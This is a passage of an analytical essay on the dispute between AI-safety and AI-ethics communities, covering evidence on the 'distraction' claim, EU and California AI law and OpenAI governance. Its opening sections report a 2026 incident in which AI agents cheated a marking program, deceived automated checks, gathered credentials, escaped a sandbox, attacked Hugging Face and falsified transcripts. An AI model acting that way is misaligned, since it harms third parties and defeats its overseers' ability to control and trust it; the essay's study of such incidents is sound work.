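Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, sees the July incident as an early loss of control. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), she called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Some of the best support for her view comes from OpenAI's technical report, which found that agents cheated and tried to exploit their surroundings more often over the course of the training that led up to the incident. They had sometimes earned rewards for this behaviour, which made them more likely to repeat it. Safety researchers had described this problem in 2016, using imaginary robots as examples. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

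The agents also collected passwords, internet access and control over other computers because these might help them pass, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. However, some agents risked ruining their own task, or ended their work early, so that others could learn how the marking program behaved. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, because an agent that already expects to fail loses little by stopping, but it is hard to reconcile with Russell's claim that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation.

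The July incident does not meet the full definition of loss of control either, because people could stop the agents once they knew about them. For more than ten days, though, OpenAI did not realise that its agents had broken out, so it could not switch them off. The agents also had a narrow goal, which was to pass a test, and nothing METR reported suggests that they had plans for afterwards.

Security specialists tend to see a more familiar kind of failure. That conclusion is in the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), and Willison calls the attack accidental. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is close to Yann LeCun's view that badly designed sandboxes were at fault.

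OpenAI's report supports much of this. The agents had shared login details and escaped through a shared service, and staff failed to connect the warnings. OpenAI now recommends giving software only the access it needs and using several independent controls, which is largely what Narayanan and Kapoor advise. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the systems around them during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. This result comes only from OpenAI and covers only one test.

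A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them took part in an attack that many of them had described as off limits. Firms also rarely have to defend themselves against the product they are testing. OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But its report describes similar behaviour in May and June, and the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta make it harder to believe such incidents are rare.

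People who put present harms first can explain the July incident without a theory of machine goals. They can point to a company that ran a hazardous experiment, restarted it after a serious breach, and let another company bear some of the consequences. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

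The company's dates make this the easiest of the three readings to document, although a court would have to decide whether OpenAI was legally negligent. The victims so far are mostly businesses and the owners of stolen credentials. OpenAI says the agents reached only limited data inside Hugging Face and that its own customers' data was unaffected. This harm is much less serious for the people affected than a wrongful arrest.

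The three readings are compatible. The argument that humans could lose control of AI already includes companies cutting corners under competitive pressure, so evidence of negligence at OpenAI supports it too. The readings differ over what would prevent the next incident: slower development of the most capable models, better containment, or penalties that make companies more careful. The two reports show that containment and supervision both failed, and that training had made the behaviour more common. They don't show whether a more capable model would also escape a well-built sandbox, which is the largest part of the disagreement.

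METR's investigation did not examine how the behaviour developed in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nor did it cover OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to answer such questions after serious incidents, and thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's report covers some of the gaps, but METR did not check OpenAI's claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed after both reports came out.

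The evidence has weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. They said they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any important removals. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

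### What would change people's minds

Theory did not persuade the sceptics in the 2023 project, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect their views. In July, the agents partly provided such a demonstration when they coordinated, deceived automated checks and broke into another company. But they were trying to pass a test, and METR's account does not report that they copied themselves elsewhere or resisted being shut down. By their own standard, the sceptics should raise their estimates of the risk somewhat, though probably by less than Cotra would like.

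LeCun would find it harder to blame the sandbox if an agent got past several independent controls that competent outsiders had checked beforehand. An agent that carried on after its operators tried to stop it would be stronger evidence, especially in ordinary use with every safeguard switched on. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves in repeated rounds.

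Evidence that reassures the safety community is harder to produce. In the 2023 project, the concerned participants said they would worry less if AI progressed for years without systems becoming able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Developers could also give new models impossible tasks and an obvious way to cheat, and count how often the models stop and tell a person. Cheating would be a clear failure, but good results would be ambiguous, because a model may have learned to behave well in general or only when it recognises a test.

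To sceptics, this can sound as if no result could count as evidence of safety. Checking what models write while they work partly answers that objection. OpenAI found that the July agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the marking program, so for now another program or a person can often catch such plans by reading the reasoning. If the reasoning stays this easy to read and the plans become rarer, there would be good reason for optimism. It would be alarming if the reasoning stopped mentioning such plans while the misconduct continued.

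A breach at a careful company would be the most informative case for people who worry first about companies' conduct. Suppose a developer had outside auditors, investigated every warning promptly and would have to pay for any damage. If its agents still broke into someone else's systems, negligence would be a poor explanation, and treating AI like any other hazardous product might not be enough. If incidents became rare once companies had to pay for the damage, accountability would seem to be most of the solution.

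Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would be influenced by whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. This is sensible up to a point, since nobody can check every claim alone and a trusted colleague's change of mind may reflect new information. But if everyone waits for trusted colleagues to move first, a group can hold its position long after the evidence has begun to count against it.

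## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

According to the distraction claim, warnings about extinction take attention, money and political effort away from present harms. If so, people who disagree about whether AI could escape human control also have a reason to contest one another's priorities. The complaint was familiar before ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, from August 2022, an arts and humanities scholar said superintelligence was easy to talk about, but this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

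The claim can mean at least four things. Talk of extinction might make the public worry less about present harms, push those harms out of the news, draw money and researchers away from them, or lead governments to regulate the wrong things. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might care about biased software as much as before while their government focuses on superintelligence.

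### Public concern

The best evidence is about the public, because it comes from experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

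Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes unlikely to be due to chance, after correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. A dash means there is no result for that experiment.

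| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If fear of extinction displaced other fears, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one did. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance (corrected P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The June experiment found a slight rise. It was larger, and its participants rated every harm, whereas those in May had each rated one of each kind. The fall in May was therefore probably chance, although half of the May participants were British and none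 of the June participants were.

In June, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Participants who took the impact question literally would presumably have rated the end of humanity as worse than biased software, so the ratings may reflect general unease more than a considered comparison.

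These results are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about deepfakes, but they are much weaker evidence about legislators. Participants read for a few minutes and answered straight afterwards, while a legislator may hear from lobbyists and constituents for months. Participants could also raise one score without lowering another, whereas a parliament has limited hours for debate. And by 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of slightly more exposure.

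Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is less cautious and states that the distraction claim "simply is not true". On bias, the post fairly points out that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she publicised the paper, so she was unlikely to be looking for a result that would please the safety community.

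### News coverage and searches

Outside an experiment, the effect of extinction stories is hard to separate from that of the general excitement about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. For evidence on public attention, the paper relies on an analysis from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety community than to its critics. That author considered each piece of evidence weak on its own.

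The analysis compared Google searches and Twitter followers before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Searches for ethics researchers and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. But searches for almost anything about AI were rising, so the author used a statistical model to estimate the effect of interest in existential risk. For ten of the fourteen topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and to reduce searches for copyright and, very slightly, for "AI ethics".

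The model assumed that no unmeasured event had affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was unrealistic. It also implied that interest in existential risk had slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, who has spent his career on that subject, so small effects in either direction probably mean little.

Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all gained followers rapidly at around the same time. This shows that critics of extinction talk found an audience, but not that people paid attention to present harms. A newspaper can quote Bender on why the pause letter was hype and print nothing about the workers who filter chatbot output. A better test would be to count articles about bias, fraud and labour conditions, and compare newspapers that covered extinction heavily with those that mostly ignored it.

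### Money and researchers

The same analysis listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present harms. The Ford grants in the table's 2023 column date from August, after the surge of interest in extinction risk. The month of the MacArthur grant is uncertain.

| Donor and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Change in yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000 to $443,000 |
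| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000 to $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000 to $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations also said they would give more than $200 million to efforts on present harms, but did not say over how many years. Donors had not abandoned the field. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities might not have shown up by then.

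The safety community can attract much larger sums. In September 2026, Canada and Germany gave Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero C$300 million, an amount comparable to everything the ten foundations had promised for present harms. These figures are not totals for the two fields, but they are consistent with the ethics community's complaint about an imbalance.

A funding imbalance shows that money was diverted only if some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms. That seems unlikely for a donor who became interested in AI because of extinction risk and might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics. Diversion is more plausible for governments, since a science ministry that gives hundreds of millions to one AI project has less left for other applicants. Both fields are small beside the industry they study. Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative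 AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 amount.

Researchers' time is limited too. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that the safety community recruits students more effectively and gets sympathetic people into influential positions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) identifies 6,442 papers about safety or ethics in a collection of 102,329 published by twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classifies 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as mixed.

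The choice of conferences partly explains the near-tie. FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, so safety was probably well ahead at the general conferences, where most AI researchers publish. But about 94 per cent of the papers were about neither subject. A student who takes up alignment is more likely to have come from that majority than from fairness research.

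### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know who works with whom. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and counted a paper as pure if it matched terms from only one list. They labelled each author by combining the scores of all their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community.

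Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. That is hard to believe, because they also classed 51 per cent of the same authors as mixed, meaning that their work matched both lists.

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed inside their own field. Those rates give the overall figure of 83.1 per cent if 47 per cent of all collaborations were within safety, 36 per cent were within ethics and 17 per cent crossed between them. That leaves no collaborations for a separate group of authors who work in both fields, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields, and assigning them to a side would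 hide the connections they make.

There is still a real separation between the two fields. If people in that network had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have been within one field.

The evidence that the connection is fragile is weaker. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields to 5 per cent of papers. In their detailed results, which cover authors rather than papers, the best-connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few people work with many others, and would exist without any divide between the fields.

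The distance between the two groups is also ambiguous. A safety researcher could reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. But ethics researchers could reach only 15 per cent of one another, so they seem to be a loose collection of small groups that are hard for anyone to reach.

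The labels are rough. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to the people refused may count partly as safety. In a check on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller then discarded irrelevant papers with a language model whose decisions closely matched those of human checkers, but the safety and ethics scores still came from the keywords. One stray term could get an author classed as mixed, so the 51 per cent figure may be too high.

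Even a complete separation would not show that one field takes anything from the other. Cardiologists and dermatologists seldom write papers together either.

### Regulation

Distraction is more plausible in government than in public opinion, because governments have little time for any one subject. The best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers had said in advance that other international processes and national policy were better suited to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others.

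The comparison works for only some harms. A city can decide by itself whether its police use face recognition. It can't do much for Kenyan workers who label data for an American company, but an international summit might.

National politics offers more evidence that attention to catastrophe does not distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The paper objects that neither side's usual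 framing suits the global South, and that rich countries' fears of extinction can attract investment at poorer countries' expense.

These examples show that governments didn't stop dealing with present harms once they heard about extinction, but not how many more laws on bias or labour there would have been without the summit and the open letters. Several of the examples also come from one country, the United States, where politicians may have had their own reasons to prefer a deepfake bill, which is popular and puts little burden on the big AI companies.

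### Whether companies gain from talk of extinction

Many people who make the distraction claim also think that companies encourage it. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Bristow and colleagues list further benefits. Warnings of extinction make a company's work sound important, which attracts ambitious recruits. Executives can call for rules on future machines while nobody regulates the ones they sell. If strict rules are introduced, they may lead to the regulatory capture Yann LeCun complains of.

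Some of the accusations conflict, since talk of extinction can hardly both prevent regulation and lead to too much of it. A company might want strict licences for new competitors and no new duties for its existing products, but talking about extinction to get this would be risky, because frightened politicians might regulate the existing products too.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies follow such a strategy. They think ChatGPT's success increased both investment and alarm, which is a simpler explanation than alarm causing the investment. They note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also argue that a company that profited from fear would have let its staff talk about safety risks. In a 2024 complaint they cite, whistleblowers told the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to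 keep staff from reporting such risks to regulators.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. A vague warning about future machines may help a company, while an employee's account of faults in its current product does not, so the same company could encourage the first and suppress the second. The evidence so far shows that executives could benefit from talk of extinction, but not that they promote it for that reason.

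Bristow and colleagues point out that well-meaning academics may help companies without knowing it when they talk about extinction. Some in the ethics community would like safety researchers to acknowledge this, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could do so without changing their forecasts.

Even proof of people's motives for warning of a danger would not show whether the danger exists. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) compares the dispute to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, their own managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price concludes that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the motives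 affect how credible the warning is. Price is not neutral, because he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

His exception matters a great deal with AI. Anyone can check the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, so it makes no difference who put it forward. But when a company says an unreleased model is too dangerous to share, outsiders often have to trust tests they cannot repeat. The company's interests are then a good reason to ask for independent testing, just as they are when it says a model is safe.

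### Attempts to join the two agendas

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Two types of AI existential risk*, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, she distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock. For example, fake videos might make people distrust official announcements, and automated fraud might make them distrust banks. An attack on the power grid that the country could once have survived might then bring down its institutions.

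On this view, countering disinformation also helps prevent catastrophe. But someone would have to show that the harms add up, since societies often correct problems one at a time, as banks do when they block a new kind of fraud. The view also makes the ethics community's work important for a reason many of its members reject. They think a wrongful arrest matters whether or not it contributes to the fall of civilisation.

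Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, would instead widen the meaning of "AI safety". They worry that tying the term to extinction drives away engineers who care about safety for other reasons, and makes people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, found by searching two academic databases in November 2023 and following up references from 11 influential papers. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The least common of their eight categories, "undesirable behavior", included research on whether an AI system would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making aircraft and medicines safe.

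Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method helped to produce that picture. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and engineers use "robust" for all kinds of routine reliability work. They also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where the safety community does much of its arguing. They acknowledge both omissions. Their review still shows that plenty of engineers work on safety without any view about extinction. But under such a broad label, a company that promised to spend a third of its research budget on safety, as Bengio and his co-authors have asked, could meet the target with reliability work it needed to do anyway.

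The two sides can share technical work with little compromise. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argued in 2020 that many principles of existential safety have counterparts in present-day systems, and that this could lead to useful collaborations. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the usual example. A researcher might find the internal signals that a hiring model uses to infer an applicant's sex, even when the CV doesn't state it, and check whether they affect the applicant's score. Similar methods could look for signals that a more capable model has detected that it is being tested.

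Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers can borrow from the ethics community too. Its experience involving affected people in system design could help safety researchers who talk about "human values" find out what people value. They also propose tests that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups fairly.

Another proposal is to focus on the human failings, such as carelessness and greed, that lie behind both present harms and possible catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would reduce many serious risks, but they doubt that it would make research on catastrophe unnecessary, because people would still need that research to find out which failings could lead to a catastrophe.

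### What a fixed budget still forces people to choose

If the engineer who wants to audit hiring software and the one who wants to study control had to submit a joint proposal, they could build an interpretability tool, try it on the hiring software and later apply it to a more capable model. But testing the software with pairs of CVs would reveal the bias sooner and more cheaply, without anyone looking inside it. The hiring software may also be too simple to teach them much about a system that could plan to deceive its operators. The joint project may well be good without being either engineer's first choice.

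Some measures, such as outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, would suit both people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe. But an auditor with forty hours still has to divide them between checking error rates for different groups and testing whether a model cheats when it detects no monitoring. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms, but accept that such conflicts may exist. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

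Price thinks limited resources are a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, because separate specialists may work inefficiently. Joint planning could save some money for both. His principle that a terrible enough danger deserves attention even at a low probability is a good reason to give the second engineer some funding, but it doesn't determine how much, or whether the money should come from the hiring audit or from the company's marketing.

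## What the disagreement changed in companies and in law

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have faced the same choice as the two engineers, over which risks to address first, on a larger scale. People on every side of the argument have tried to influence them. That influence is easy to overstate, because a law that follows an open letter may have had other causes. The evidence is strongest where decision-makers appointed one of the engineers or gave an engineer's argument as their reason.

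### The Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He quoted the statement in full in a speech on 26 October, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk for now. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

Two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened, more than 100 trade unions, charities and individuals wrote to Rishi Sunak to call it a "missed opportunity", because big technology companies dominated the event while the workers and communities that AI already affected had no say. Their examples included an employee who loses his job to an algorithm's decision and a loan applicant whose postcode counts against her. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng signed a separate statement, organised by the browser maker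 Mozilla, that called it naive to think that only tight company control of AI models could prevent harm to society.

On the first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave a speech at the American embassy in London about the word "existential". She accepted that AI-made bioweapons and huge cyberattacks were existential threats. Then she described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition.

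The last example is close to the danger that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru raised in *Gender Shades*. President Biden had met Buolamwini in June 2023, so the White House knew of her work, but Harris credited nobody. Harris used "existential" in a new sense, since losing health cover may kill one man without threatening humanity. She argued that harms to individuals deserved the same urgency as threats to humanity.

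The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also backed a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test frontier models.

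Bengio's appointment and Sunak's quotation are good evidence that the safety community influenced the summit. The critics had less influence. The declaration recognised their concerns, but most of the new money and staff went to testing the most capable models. The British institute did also study AI's effects on society.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the pause letter. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. A company selling software for this would have to check its data for bias, keep records and let a person oversee the results. The rules depended on how a product was used, which is largely the ethics community's approach.

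The EU's draft AI Act regulated AI systems according to their intended use. ChatGPT didn't fit that plan, because one model can write a poem or rank a CV. Engineers on both sides of the disagreement wanted the law to cover the model itself. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for this before ChatGPT came out. In April 2023 Gebru and dozens of other experts published a brief that also called for it, arguing that developers should not be able to pass all responsibility to the businesses that use their models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The French company Mistral, which was developing open models, had lobbied against strict rules.

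Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to include both sets of rules. Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" also has to test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than ten trillion trillion calculations. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include models that copy themselves, problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and harmful bias and discrimination.

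The phrase about human intent almost certainly comes from the safety community. But the rules for general-purpose models can't be credited to that community alone, because Gebru and her allies had also asked for binding duties, and lawmakers could see for themselves how popular ChatGPT was.

Since then, the law's rules for the most powerful models have moved ahead of its high-risk rules. In July 2025, a group of independent experts finished a code of practice that shows developers how to comply, and Bengio chaired part of the work. The code requires developers of the most powerful models to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but The National Law Review's "EU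 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the European Union postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

An engineer who wanted the hiring audit therefore has to wait for the rules that would require it, while one who studies control can already cite the law when asking for funding. The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards and businesses' need for simpler rules; the safety community did not cause it. The same amendments also helped some victims of present harms by banning AI-made sexual images of people who have not consented.

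### California's SB 1047

The disagreement was clearest in California, where famous engineers took opposite sides on a single bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than a hundred trillion trillion calculations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a developer that broke these rules if its model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

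Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it mostly required companies to do what they had already promised. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested amendments, and after Wiener adopted several of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from OpenAI, publicly supported the bill.

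LeCun said the bill rested on an illusion about existential risk and would kill open models. Ng argued that it regulated a technology when it should have regulated uses. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet image collection, wrote in Fortune that a developer cannot switch off a model others have downloaded, so companies would stop sharing models that universities depend on. She added that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Li had an interest in the outcome because she had recently founded a company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill, but her point about downloaded models is correct. Supporters replied that Wiener had amended the bill so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

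The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He still said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

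His complaint that the bill ignored how AI is used is close to Ng's, and when he announced the veto he named Li as one of three experts who would help him write better rules. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most open letters. It doesn't show that Li's arguments decided the matter, because large companies and several members of Congress had also pressed him to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, one of those members, cited Li.

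The engineers who lost got part of what they wanted a year later. Li and her two colleagues recommended that developers be more open and that whistleblowers be protected, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of writing one plan to satisfy SB 53 while running its business by another. If he is right, outsiders learn less from a published plan than Li's group hoped.

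### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had covered both agendas by telling federal agencies to guard against discrimination and making developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.

Three weeks later France hosted the next big summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. Bengio presented the report he had begun after Bletchley, but investment dominated the event. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government explained that the statement said too little about national security. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase unions and charities had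 used about Bletchley.

On 14 February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes. His department said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute therefore dropped one of the ethics community's main subjects but kept most of the safety community's, including frontier models and loss of control.

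Elections explain the policy changes of 2025 better than any argument among engineers does. Britain's decision to have a public body give up present harms and keep catastrophes is weak evidence for the distraction claim, because governments had become less interested in existential risk by then. Britain was trying to stay close to the new American administration, which disliked both regulation and research on bias. In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan directed the American standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, a change no leading safety researcher had asked for.

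### OpenAI's board and the departures of 2024

A non-profit board controls OpenAI, and its duty is to humanity rather than investors. On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted to dismiss him included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-leader of its research on controlling superintelligent systems, and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University.

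More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever was one of them, and said he regretted his part in Altman's removal. Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

Participants disagree about whether the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman was a battle between safety and profit, as many people took it to be. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company afterward, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Lawyers OpenAI later hired reviewed more than 30,000 documents and, according to the company's summary of March 2024, blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former board member, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and that the directors had learned about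 ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

These accounts are compatible, because a board that cannot believe what an executive tells it about safety has a problem with both honesty and safety. No director has cited a dangerous model as the reason, however, so the crisis can't be counted as a decision about extinction. In practice, the crisis showed that directors could not restrain the company if its staff and investors refused to go along with them.

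Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the control research together, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported that the team never got it. After they left, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

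Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, even though he thought refusing would cost him his shares. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would no longer enforce such agreements. On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public when other channels failed.

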